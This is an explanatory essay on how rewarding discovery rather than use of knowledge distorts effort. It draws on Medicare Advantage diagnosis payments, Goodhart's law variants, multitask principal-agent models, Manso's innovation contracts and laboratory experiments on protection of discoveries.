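# Rewarding discovery versus rewarding use: how incentive schemes distort the search for knowledge

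## Finding, using and paying for knowledge

Knowledge brings a benefit when somebody discovers something and somebody acts on it. Governments, employers, scientific bodies and the designers of learning programs often reward these two steps separately, and they often reward discovery because a paper, a patent or a new diagnosis is easy to count. Researchers in economics, organisation theory and machine learning study what happens when one step is rewarded more than the other. Effort moves toward the step with the larger reward. If that step is discovery, the number of discoveries can rise while the benefit from them stalls.

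Medicare Advantage is a large example. In this American program, the federal government pays private insurers to manage the care of people who are 65 and older or disabled. An insurer receives a lump sum for each member, and a larger one for a sicker member to cover the more expensive care. Each serious new diagnosis on file therefore raises the insurer's income. The diagnosis is the discovery, and the treatment that follows is its use. The insurer pays for treatment out of the lump sum and earns nothing more for providing it.

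HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, estimated that insurers received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments or in chart reviews linked to them. For 1.7 million members, the data showed no other visit, procedure, test or supply connected with the diagnosis. Almost two-thirds of the money came from assessments in members' homes and the chart reviews linked to them. Insurers or their contractors, rather than the member's own doctor, often carry out both the assessments and the reviews. When the report came out on 24 October 2024, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) noted that UnitedHealth Group and Humana accounted for over $5.4 billion of the total.

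According to the inspector general, either the diagnoses were wrong and the payments improper, or the diagnoses were right and people with serious conditions went without care. UnitedHealthcare replied, in Becker's *Medicare Advantage plans made $7.5B from 'questionable' assessments in 2023*, that this analysis took a misleading and incomplete view of the data and that home visits lead to follow-on care for the vast majority of patients. A missing record is weaker evidence than a missing treatment, but the payment formula gave the insurer the same money in either case.

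### Exploration and exploitation

The best-known account of finding and using knowledge is March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), which classes search, experimentation, risk taking, play and discovery as exploration, and refinement, production, efficiency and execution as exploitation. Narrower definitions are more convenient for questions of pay. Finding is effort spent learning something not yet known, and using is effort spent benefiting from what people already know. Formal models of research often treat the two separately. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), for instance, each player chooses how much to invest in research and how much in exploiting existing knowledge, and each activity has its own reward and cost.

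Exploring and exploiting draw on the same time, money and attention. March wrote that an organisation that only explores puts resources into experiments but gains little from them, and ends up with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence". An organisation that only exploits gets stuck with a method that works but is worse than others it never tried.

March expected organisations to drift toward exploitation. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to another department or to society at large, while the returns from improving a familiar activity come quickly and are easy to trace. Practice widens this gap because organisations get better results from activities they are skilled at, so they do them more and become more skilled. Eventually an organisation is so good at an inferior method that a superior one looks unattractive.

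One of his simulations shows how using existing knowledge too eagerly can cut short the search for more. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Each of 50 people holds a belief, or no belief, about each fact, and the organisation has an official code of beliefs that starts out blank. In every period, people who differ from the code adopt its view with some probability, and the code shifts toward the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and beliefs stop changing, whether or not they are true. Across 80 runs of each setting, organisations ended up with the most accurate beliefs when the code changed quickly and people adopted it slowly, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who differ from it, and people who adopt it quickly soon no longer do.

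This drift is a good reason to reward discovery more. Evaluators may add to the drift. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI research and peer review, cites work by Boudreau and colleagues in which randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. So a reward for discovery can correct a real bias. Its size and trigger should depend on what a discovery is worth.

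### What a discovery is worth

A discovery is worth the improvement it makes in later decisions. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and an invented example shows how to calculate it.

A health service gives treatment A, which cures 60 of every 100 patients. Treatment B is new, and doctors think it equally likely to cure 80 in 100 or only 30. Without a trial the doctors stay with A, since B promises 55 cures on average. A trial would settle B's true cure rate. If the answer is 80, the doctors switch, and if it is 30, they keep A and its 60 cures. The value of the trial, before its cost, is the average result with the trial minus the result without it:

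(0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60) − 60 = 10 cures per 100 patients.

Suppose doctors think treatment C is equally likely to cure 50 or 20 patients in 100. A trial of C could be flawless, and its result true, new and publishable. But both possible cure rates are below A's 60, so patients would get A whatever the result, and the value of the information is zero.

The trial of B has an even chance of changing nothing, but its value lies in the chance that it will change which treatment patients get. Anyone who judges searches only by their results will undervalue sensible ones that found nothing useful. The ten cures also depend on doctors acting on the result. If B's true rate is 80 but only a quarter of patients get it, the gain is 5 cures per 100 patients instead of 20.

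One objection to the verdict on C is that a result that changes no treatment today might help a chemist design something better. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, allow for this in a model where knowledge both shapes society's policies and guides the search for further discoveries. In the model, research on questions more novel than their immediate benefit would justify can be worthwhile, because it improves how knowledge develops afterwards. But a discovery's benefit does not always rise with the novelty of the question. A zero in the calculation above therefore covers only the decisions listed, and a funder who wants to pay for later benefits needs a reason beyond novelty to expect them.

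### Discovery rewards, use rewards and proxies

Suppose the health service pays researchers a fixed sum for every completed trial. Trials of B and C now earn the same, so if C is easier to test, researchers have a reason to test it first. The fixed sum is a discovery reward, which means payment, credit (such as scientific credit for being first) or a training signal given for a find, whether or not anyone uses it. A use reward is given only when somebody applies the knowledge and produces a benefit, as when the health service pays for each additional patient cured.

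Rewarding the use of knowledge is hard in practice, although it seems the obvious choice. Trials end on known dates and are easy to count, but the cures come years later and depend on many other people. Funders therefore often reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome they want.

Economists analyse such arrangements as a relation between a principal and an agent. The principal (a funder, an employer or a government) gives a task to an agent that has its own interests and knows more about its work than the principal can observe. The principal therefore cannot pay for good work directly and has to pay for something it can observe. If an agent has several tasks and only some are measured, paying for those draws effort away from the others. Holmström and Milgrom published a model of this multitask problem in 1991. In Medicare Advantage, the government is the principal,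 the insurers are its agents and the recorded diagnosis is the proxy for a patient's need for care.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when the authorities start using it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". More precisely, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or programs are rewarded for scoring well on the measure.

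El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, particularly on how often it is extremely large. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, they fill the top of any ranking based on the measure.

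Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy. They separate four mechanisms. With useful knowledge as the goal and a count of discoveries as the proxy, examples would be:

- Regressional: a funder picks the laboratory with the most discoveries this year, and so picks good luck along with good science.
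- Extremal: more discoveries meant more useful knowledge among laboratories that reported two to ten a year, but the relationship fails for one that reports two hundred.
- Causal: a ministry notices that good laboratories file many discovery reports and orders every laboratory to file one a month, which adds reports and no knowledge.
- Adversarial: a researcher who wants promotion cuts one discovery into five reports because the promotion committee counts reports.

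In the regressional variant, M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. If G and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variance, then the best estimate for a laboratory ten points above average on M is that it is only five points above average on G. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics gives the right discount. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. These claims are compatible because the discount corrects the funder's forecast, but a prize for the highest count still partly rewards luck. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between M and G looks sound over the whole observed range.

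Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes what they call cobra effects. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. These cases are distinctive because the reward itself gives the agent a motive to raise the measure, a risk that discovery rewards share.

### What can lie behind a rising count

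When the number of discoveries rises after an increase in the reward for discovery, the benefit may rise too. If it doesn't, the cause may be diverted effort, diluted discoveries or manufactured discoveries, each of which needs a different remedy.

A reward for discovery can produce real discoveries by diverting effort from use. In a hypothetical health service with ten teams, each team that works on discovery produces one useful result a year, and each team that works on use brings one result a year into clinics, where it yields ten extra cures. With five teams on each side, the service gets five discoveries and 50 cures. If a discovery reward moves three teams from use to discovery, the service gets eight discoveries but only 20 cures. The opposite error loses just as many cures, because two teams on discovery give the eight teams on use only two results to apply.

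All eight discoveries would pass an audit. The count still measures discoveries accurately, so diverted effort is Goodhart-like only in a broad sense. The link between discoveries and cures has broken, and whether that is a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition depends on whether one calls discoveries or cures the goal.

The number of discoveries is a poor measure of progress when it rises because each discovery is smaller, weaker or less useful, as when researchers test C instead of B or split one result into five. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites Smaldino and McElreath, who argued in 2016 that selection by publication can spread weaker research practices even without deliberate misconduct.

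Manufactured discoveries have no real discovery behind them. They can come from invented data, or from an honest but false result that nobody checks. How common they become depends heavily on checking, and *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) offers a small model of why. A researcher divides one unit of effort between honest work, which would survive a careful check, and polish, which only improves appearances. Reviewers check properly with probability q and otherwise judge by appearances, so the return on polish is (1 − q)γ, where γ is how well polish works on a reviewer who doesn't check. As checks become rarer, effort shifts to polish. Once (1 − q)γ reaches the return on the first bit of honest work, the researcher's best choice is to do none. The model is stylised and has no data behind it, but it gives a definite reason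 to expect manufactured discoveries where claims are made faster than they are checked.

The Medicare case probably contains more than one of these distortions. Some diagnoses lacked adequate support. *Government Watchdog Agency Finds that Every High-Risk Acute Stroke Diagnosis Submitted*, from Healthcare Uncovered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, describes a federal audit in which medical records supported none of 97 sampled diagnoses of acute stroke. The records often showed an old stroke, which generally does not raise the payment. Because the sample covered high-risk codes, it gives no error rate for diagnoses in general. Pifer Parduhn's *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (September 2026) reports audits of two plans that frequently exaggerated their members' health needs, which led to almost $180 million in overpayments over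 two years.

Other evidence suggests that the diagnoses were not manufactured. UnitedHealth said that an external review had found medical records to support almost 97% of the diagnoses from its home visits (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). If that figure is right, it suggests that the patients had the conditions, but it doesn't show whether anyone treated them, which the inspector general also questioned. KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (2026) describes how insurers' reviews of patient charts can add conditions that patients haven't asked their doctors to treat. Such a diagnosis, even if true, may be worth as little as the trial of C.

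Fixing one distortion can leave another in place. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced in its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) that diagnoses from chart reviews with no link to a specific patient encounter will stop raising payments in 2027, except for members who switch insurers. This should remove some unsupported diagnoses. But because the rule requires only an encounter, insurers will still be paid for members whose genuine diagnoses go untreated. The inspector general had also recommended that CMS restrict and audit diagnoses that come only from home assessments. CMS did not agree to either recommendation, and both remain open.

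## How two rates of pay divide one agent's effort

Anyone who pays for knowledge sets two rates, one for discovering it and one for using it, even if one is zero. The agent then decides how much work to put into each. In the simplest case, where the agent has no rivals, economists can calculate when a higher reward for discovery leads to more use and when it leads only to more discoveries.

### When the payer can measure only one task

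Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over how to pay schoolteachers. Reformers wanted to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores to make the teachers work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would drill the basic skills that appear in tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests missed. They preferred a fixed salary to a bonus based on only part of the job.

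In the model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and more effort on one can make effort on another more costly. The principal sees only imperfect measures of the results. It pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Suppose it can measure task 1 (basic skills) but not task 2 (higher-order thinking). If the agent does not mind risk, the best rate for task 1 is

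rate = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2, and d is the effort on task 2 that each extra unit of effort on task 1 displaces. The principal should pay what the extra drilling is worth minus the value of the teaching it displaces.

Suppose extra drilling is worth 10, extra teaching of higher-order skills is worth 12, and each hour of drilling displaces half an hour of higher-order teaching. The best rate is then 10 − 6 = 4. If the higher-order teaching is worth 30, the formula gives −5, so the principal would want to charge teachers for good scores. Teachers could avoid the charge by letting scores fall, so the principal does best to pay no bonus. This holds even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If instead teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, d is negative and the rate should be higher than B₁.

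A flat wage works only if people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they do, because most people like to work up to a point and need extra pay only beyond it. In their example, a builder renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous, attentive to detail or willing to give advice, and a job done with no care is worthless. On a flat fee, the builder puts in a comfortable amount of work and is happy to divide it as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the flat fee is best. The result is this extreme because the builder finds an hour on one task exactly as burdensome as an hour on the other. Where tasks compete less directly, as in the teaching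 example, a small bonus can still make sense.

Researchers who earn a fee for each completed trial are in a similar position if nobody can measure the time they spend helping clinics adopt the results. A higher fee brings more trials but less help, so the funder can get more help by lowering it. The funder can also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the principal should group easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and put the rest into another with weak ones. The funder could then pay one team per completed trial and pay a separate adoption team by salary, provided that the adoption team doesn't need the people who ran the trials.

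Real contracts often look like this. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite American fast-food chains, in which franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A manager with a sales bonus could neglect the restaurant at the company's expense, whereas a franchisee who neglects it loses part of its value. These contracts fit the model, but they are not a controlled test of it.

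### When one agent both finds and applies

Drilling and creative teaching can happen at the same time, but someone must make a discovery before anyone can apply it. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* includes this order in its model. The paper is mainly about competition, but it begins with a single agent with exclusive use of its discoveries.

The agent finds an amount r and applies an amount w, which cannot be larger than r. It earns a discovery reward R_r for each unit found and a use reward R_a for each unit applied. Each activity has a cost c, and every further unit costs more than the one before. The agent's net income is

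r·R_r + w·R_a − c(r) − c(w)

If w could exceed r, the agent would keep finding until the cost of one more find, c′(r), equaled R_r, and keep applying until c′(w) equaled R_a. Because these costs rise with the amount, the agent would do more of whichever activity pays more.

If discovery pays more than use, the agent will find more than it applies, because nothing prevents it from doing so. It chooses how much to discover, r, and how much to apply, w, so that the marginal cost of each equals its rate of pay: c′(r) = R_r and c′(w) = R_a. The difference, r − w, goes unused.

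If use pays at least as well as discovery, the agent would like to apply at least as much as it finds. It can't apply more than it finds, so it applies everything, and w = r. Each find then earns both rewards and incurs both costs, so the agent stops when 2c′(r) = R_r + R_a.

*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* covers only the second case, because it assumes that use pays at least as well as discovery. Its printed proof drops the term c′(r) partway through, so it appears to show that the agent applies every find whatever the rates of pay. With the term restored, the result still holds under the paper's assumption, but not without it. The case with unused finds is therefore an extension of the published model.

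For a numerical example, let c(x) = x²/2, so c′(x) = x. The two rates add up to 4 in every row below.

| Discovery reward | Use reward | Found | Applied | Unused | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If the payer offers 3 per discovery and 1 per application, it spends 10 and gets three discoveries, one of which the agent applies. With the rates reversed, the payer spends 8 and gets two discoveries, both applied. A payer who judges the scheme by the number of discoveries will choose the first, which costs more and leads to half as many applications.

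The last three rows are identical because an agent can't collect the use reward without finding something first. A use reward therefore pays for discovery as well, but the reverse isn't true. If both rates start at 1, the agent finds one thing and applies it, for total pay of 2. If the payer then raises the discovery reward to 3, discoveries triple and use doesn't change. If the payer raises the use reward to 3 instead, discoveries and use both double.

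In this example, finding and applying have separate costs, so the extra discoveries sit unused but take no effort away from applying. The outcome is worse if both activities draw on the same hours, as the builder's tasks do. With a shared cost of (r + w)²/2 and rates of 3 for finding and 1 for applying, an hour of finding earns three times as much as an hour of applying, so the agent finds three things and applies none. With the rates reversed, it finds one thing and applies it.

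The case for paying for use depends on some strong assumptions. One is that there is only one agent, so nobody else can apply its discovery first and take the use reward. Another is that there is no risk, so a given effort always yields the same finds and applications. In practice, a use reward usually arrives later than a discovery reward and depends more on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom calculate that the compensation a cautious agent needs for uncertain pay rises with the square of the rate, so tripling the rate multiplies that compensation by nine. The scheme with rates of 1 and 3 could therefore cost more than the table suggests.

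The model also assumes that the payer can always measure use. A payer who can't must set the use reward at zero, and the agent then applies nothing, whatever the discovery reward. Lowering the discovery reward saves money in that case, but it increases use only if the agent has some other reason to apply what it finds, such as the builder's willingness to do a good job on a flat fee.

### What the agent looks for

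Rewards also influence which discoveries an agent tries to make. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) models a buyer who pays an expert for proof, such as a firm deciding whether a question belongs in a test of AI systems. The expert already has a private opinion. If the fee is the same for proof either way, the expert looks for the proof that is more likely to turn up. The buyer would usually prefer the expert to look for the opposite proof, because finding it would change the decision.

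Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a question is sound and looks for proof. If the expert finds it, the firm keeps the question, as it would have done without the search. A thorough search can still be useful, because finding nothing can then change the firm's decision. If the expert had only an even chance of finding proof that exists, the question is still two-thirds likely to be sound after an empty search, and the firm keeps it. If the chance was 90%, an empty search lowers the probability that the question is sound to below 30%, and the firm drops it.

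Zou finds that when search is cheap, the buyer should pay equally for both kinds of proof, since a small fee is enough to get a thorough search. When search costs more, the buyer should pay for only one kind, even though mistakes in either direction are equally harmful. Experts who expect the other answer then look for evidence that would change the buyer's mind. At still higher costs, some experts search so lightly that neither a proof nor an empty search affects the decision. The buyer still pays for their proofs because the same fee rewards experts whose evidence is useful. These proofs are worth no more than the trial of treatment C, which could not have changed any patient's treatment. Zou's result is theoretical and assumes that there are two possible answers and that proof is never wrong.

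### When pay for results stops the search

A use reward looked so good in the one-agent model partly because finding was certain. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether a new method will work, and an agent whose pay depends on immediate results may never try it. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this problem over two periods. In each period the agent can use an old method with a known chance of success, try a new one with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method looks worse than the old one at first, but a single success makes it look better than the old one.

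For example, suppose the old method works half the time. The new one is equally likely to be a good method that works 80% of the time or a bad one that works 10% of the time, so its first attempt has a 45% chance. A success makes it more likely that the method is good, and the chance for the second attempt rises to about 72%. After a failure, the agent goes back to the old method. The expected number of successes is

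- old method in both periods: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- new method first: 0.45 + (0.45 × 0.72) + (0.55 × 0.5) = 1.05

The new method is more likely to fail in the first period, but it is worth trying because of its advantage in the second. The overall advantage is small, so an agent who earns the same sum for every success will try the new method only if it takes hardly any more effort than the old one. If a success in the first period pays more than twice as much as one in the second, the agent will stay with the old method even when both take the same effort.

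The principal in Manso's model can't see which method the agent uses and has to go by the results. In the example, the four possible sequences have these probabilities:

| Results | Old method in both periods | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 25% | 32.5% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 12.5% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 27.5% |
| Failure, then failure | 25% | 27.5% |

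Success followed by failure is the only sequence that becomes less likely when the agent tries the new method, so a principal who wants the agent to try it should pay least for that sequence. Manso proves that the best contract pays nothing for a success in the first period but rewards an agent who succeeds in both. It also pays an agent who fails and then succeeds, so that the agent doesn't give up after a bad start. An agent who succeeds and then fails also has one success but gets nothing.

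If a new method is very likely to fail at first, an early failure can be better evidence that the agent tried it than two successes. The best contract may then pay for the failure itself, and an agent who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. But a shirking agent also fails, so Manso's contract offers enough for two successes that shirking isn't worthwhile.

The principal also has to commit for both periods. If it can promise pay for only one period at a time, a reward for early success pushes the agent toward the old method, and a reward for early failure encourages shirking. When the new method takes much more effort, no series of short contracts will get the agent to try it. Threatening to dismiss the agent after an early failure discourages shirking but also makes the old method safer. Manso's *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate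 Governance, 2008) gives tenure, debtor-friendly bankruptcy laws and golden parachutes (large payments to departing executives) as examples of protection against failure that encourages people to explore.

Most of the money in this contract still rewards use. The agent earns it by succeeding later, often with the method it discovered, and earns nothing merely for trying something new. A bonus for each new method tried would encourage searches as pointless as the trial of C. Payment for early failure is closer to a discovery reward and shares some of that weakness, which is why Manso's contract never uses it alone. So when agents search too little, it may be better to reward later use than to pay more for discovery.

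### A laboratory test with lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas with 379 people, most of whom ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then learned their profit. In a letter, the previous manager recommended sour, expensive, green lemonade in the business district, and admitted never having tried another location. The most profitable choice was sweet, cheap, pink lemonade at the school. Anyone who moved there had to change at least two other things substantially just to match the old profit, so early attempts were likely to lose money.

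The experimenters paid three groups differently. The third contract follows Manso's theory by ignoring early results and rewarding later ones.

| Pay | People | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | At the school in the final period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% | 60% | 102 francs |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 francs |
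| Half of profits in periods 11–20 | 47 | 82% | over 80% | 111 francs |

(The franc was the experiment's own currency, worth one US cent.) The people on the third contract earned the least on average but made the highest profits. Even in the first ten periods, when nothing they did earned them money directly, they spent longer on their decisions than the fixed-wage group and kept fuller records. A standard theory of effort would predict that they'd be idle in those periods. Those who received half of all profits worked hard too, but mostly at adjusting the previous manager's recipe.

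Ederer and Manso also tested the threat of dismissal. Two more groups had the third contract, but their stands would close after ten periods if profits until then were below 800 francs. Among people whose stands stayed open, only 45% of one group were at the school at the end, compared with 65% of the other group, who were promised 250 francs if their stands closed. When Ederer and Manso counted everybody and looked at locations after the tenth period, the threat still seemed to do harm, but the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically significant.

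The effect does not seem to have depended mainly on people taking the contract as a hint about the best strategy. To test this, the experimenters showed another 70 people both profit-sharing contracts and let a die decide which one each person got. Of those who rolled the delayed contract, 69% ended at the school.

The experimenters put a better location in the game. The experiment is good evidence about how to pay people when a search is worthwhile, but someone paying for a search outside the laboratory doesn't know beforehand whether a better location exists.

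### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research, for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, on targeting genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained strong data in time. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work.

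*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways to fund scientists. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a project with defined results, and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, usually appointed scientists for five years and let them change direction freely. Those who lost their appointment received two more years of support while they looked for other funding.

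HHMI's first review was lenient and its second was stricter. About 15% of appointments ended at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. The scientists' achievements predicted who passed the second review but not who passed the first. This is close to Manso's contract, which tolerates early failure but requires later success.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who depended mostly on grants such as those from the NIH. By its preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and almost doubled the number of papers among the 1% most cited. The appointed scientists also published 35% more papers with a citation rank below that of their lowest-ranked paper from before the appointment. Their work moved toward newer topics, and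 its keywords overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier papers.

HHMI's appointees had unusually strong records just before they were chosen, so they may have been about to do brilliant work anyway. To address this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees, and compared changes in each scientist's output as well as levels. The two groups followed similar paths before the appointments and for about three years afterwards, then the HHMI scientists pulled ahead. The flops are also hard to explain if HHMI simply picked the best scientists, who should not produce more failures. But Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that the selection committee was good at spotting people who were about to take bigger risks.

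Another difficulty is that HHMI gave its scientists generous research budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists did. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the move to new topics does not depend on how much a scientist publishes. That answers part of the objection, but a larger budget may also make it easier to start something new. The study can't separate the effect of lenient early reviews from those of longer terms, better feedback and freedom to change projects, because HHMI offered them together. The HHMI scientists had also already shown exceptional promise, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how easily, or at what cost, funders could extend the scheme to many more scientists.

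## What changes when searchers compete for the same knowledge

In the one-agent model, a reward for use also rewarded discovery, because the agent had to find something before it could collect. This works only if no one else can use the agent's discoveries. When rivals can use them too, they can collect use rewards without contributing to the search.

### Why a use reward fails when everyone can use a find

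*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* extends the one-agent model to n agents. Everything they find goes into a common pool, and each agent chooses how much to find, r, and how much work to put into applying what is in the pool. Only one agent can profit from each application, so the agents divide the applications in proportion to this work. An agent who does a quarter of it gets a quarter of the applications.

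In a symmetric equilibrium, all the agents behave alike and none can gain by changing its behaviour. One more find then has three effects on the finder's income:

- It earns the discovery reward, R_r.
- It adds one application to the pool, of which the finder gets 1/n on average, worth R_a/n.
- It adds work, because the finder has to compete for that application. Agents work harder until the cost of a little more work equals the value of the larger share it wins. At that point, the work on each find costs an agent R_a(n − 1)/n².

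Subtracting the cost of competing from the finder's share leaves R_a/n − R_a(n − 1)/n² = R_a/n². The agent therefore searches until

c′(r) = R_r + R_a/n²

The formula in the main text is correct, but the proof in the paper's appendix omits the cost of competing and arrives at R_a/n. With protection, each finder has the exclusive right to apply what it finds, and the one-agent solution, c′(r) = (R_r + R_a)/2, holds again.

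Suppose the payer offers no discovery reward and a use reward of 4, and costs are c(x) = x²/2, as in the earlier example.

| Agents | Found by each, with protection | Found by all, with protection | Found by each, without | Found by all, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Without protection, adding searchers reduces the total number of discoveries. The agents still apply everything they find, but four agents do about three and a half times as much application work as their single find requires. A discovery reward avoids this weakness because the finder receives all of R_r however many rivals it has.

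The paper's example has four agents, a discovery reward of 16 and a use reward of 26.6. Without protection, a finder's share of the use reward is 6.65, but competing for it costs 4.99, which leaves 1.66, so the agent searches until one more find costs about 17.7. With protection, the agent searches until that cost reaches 21.3, which means about 20% more search if costs rise as in the table.

According to the paper, protection increases the search for discoveries if

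R_a/R_r > n²/(n² − 2)

The right-hand side is 2 for two agents, about 1.14 for four and close to 1 for many. Protection gives the finder the whole reward for use but also all the work of applying the find, so it helps only if that reward is large enough. In the example the ratio is 1.66, above the 1.14 for four agents.

The condition is stricter than necessary. The equilibrium formula applies only when agents do more application work than their finds require, which happens only if R_a/R_r exceeds n²/(n² − n − 1), or about 1.45 for four agents. Below that ratio, a case the paper doesn't work out, agents do exactly as much application work as their finds require, and the equilibrium becomes c′(r) = (n·R_r + R_a)/(n + 1). This is still lower than with protection whenever use is rewarded more than discovery. In this model, then, protection encourages discovery under that condition for any number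 of rivals.

A payer who wants everyone to be able to use the finds can leave them unprotected and raise the discovery reward instead. In the example with four agents, raising it from 16 to about 20 would produce as much search as there was with protection, because the extra discovery pay makes up for the use rewards that go to rivals.

### A treasure hunt with and without protection

The same paper tests the model in a computer game with 154 students. In the game, 120 students played in groups of four, half of them with protection and half without, and 34 played alone. Treasure lay in 5% of the board's 2,100 cells, in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320. The other two were worth 80 each but were much easier to find, with at least a one in three chance per search.

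In each of 50 rounds, every player learned the cost of a search, which varied at random between 5 and 35, and decided whether to search. Players saw everyone's finds but only their own failures. With protection, whoever found the first treasure in a cluster had the exclusive right to dig around it. Each group played four games.

| | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate for first finds | 0.60 | 0.53 |
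| Search rate for follow-on finds | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Searches per treasure | about 7 | 8.4 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.72 as the follow-on rate with protection.)

As the model predicts, players with protection searched less for follow-on finds, and the difference was statistically significant. Without rivals, they could wait for a round when searching was cheap. Some of the extra searching in the unprotected groups was wasted because players dug in the same cell or competed for the two treasures left in a cluster.

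The difference for first finds was not statistically significant. The experimenters' explanation is that people who learn from experience underweight rare events, so they respond more to how often a search pays off than to how much. Protection makes a first find more valuable but no more likely. In a further test, cutting the first prize from 320 to 260 had no significant effect on people playing alone.

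That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. People who underweight rare rewards should search too little for first treasures, yet the typical player in both conditions searched slightly more than was optimal in theory. The cut in the prize should have lowered the search rate by only about four percentage points, a difference that would be easy to miss with so few solitary players. The main comparison is also imprecise. After statistical adjustment, protection raised the search rate for first finds by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 5, which is compatible with both no effect and the predicted increase of roughly 10 points.

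The clearest benefit of protection in the game was better coordination. When a cluster was marked off, other players knew to dig elsewhere, so each treasure took fewer searches. In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, Kitch had already compared patents to mining claims, which let one party organise the work on a site, and argued that the usual view of patents as rewards is incomplete. But coordination doesn't always require exclusive rights. The experimenters suggest that searchers could share information about their failures, which would prevent some duplication and leave everyone free to follow up a find.

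Secrecy could discourage rivals from searching. Players with protection were 2 percentage points more likely to look for a first treasure just after someone else had found one. If inventors hid their successes, rivals would lose this encouragement.

The game leaves out much of what matters in research. Every first find led to exactly two more, and the first was always worth the most. The experimenters mention mRNA vaccines as a counterexample, since adapting the technology to Covid seems to have earned more than the original work. Players couldn't sell their digging rights to someone with lower costs, and nobody needed an original idea. The rules also made duplicate finds especially costly without protection, because two players who dug up the same treasure each got only a fifth of its value. With protection, one of them got all of it.

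Other experiments are inconclusive. The paper cites two, by Torrance and Tomlinson and by Brüggemann and colleagues, in which protection reduced the number and quality of innovations, and two more that showed little or no effect.

### When being first pays too much

In the shared-knowledge model, finders earn too little because rivals take much of the benefit. Hirshleifer (1971) argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that the first person to learn something can instead earn more than the knowledge is worth to society.

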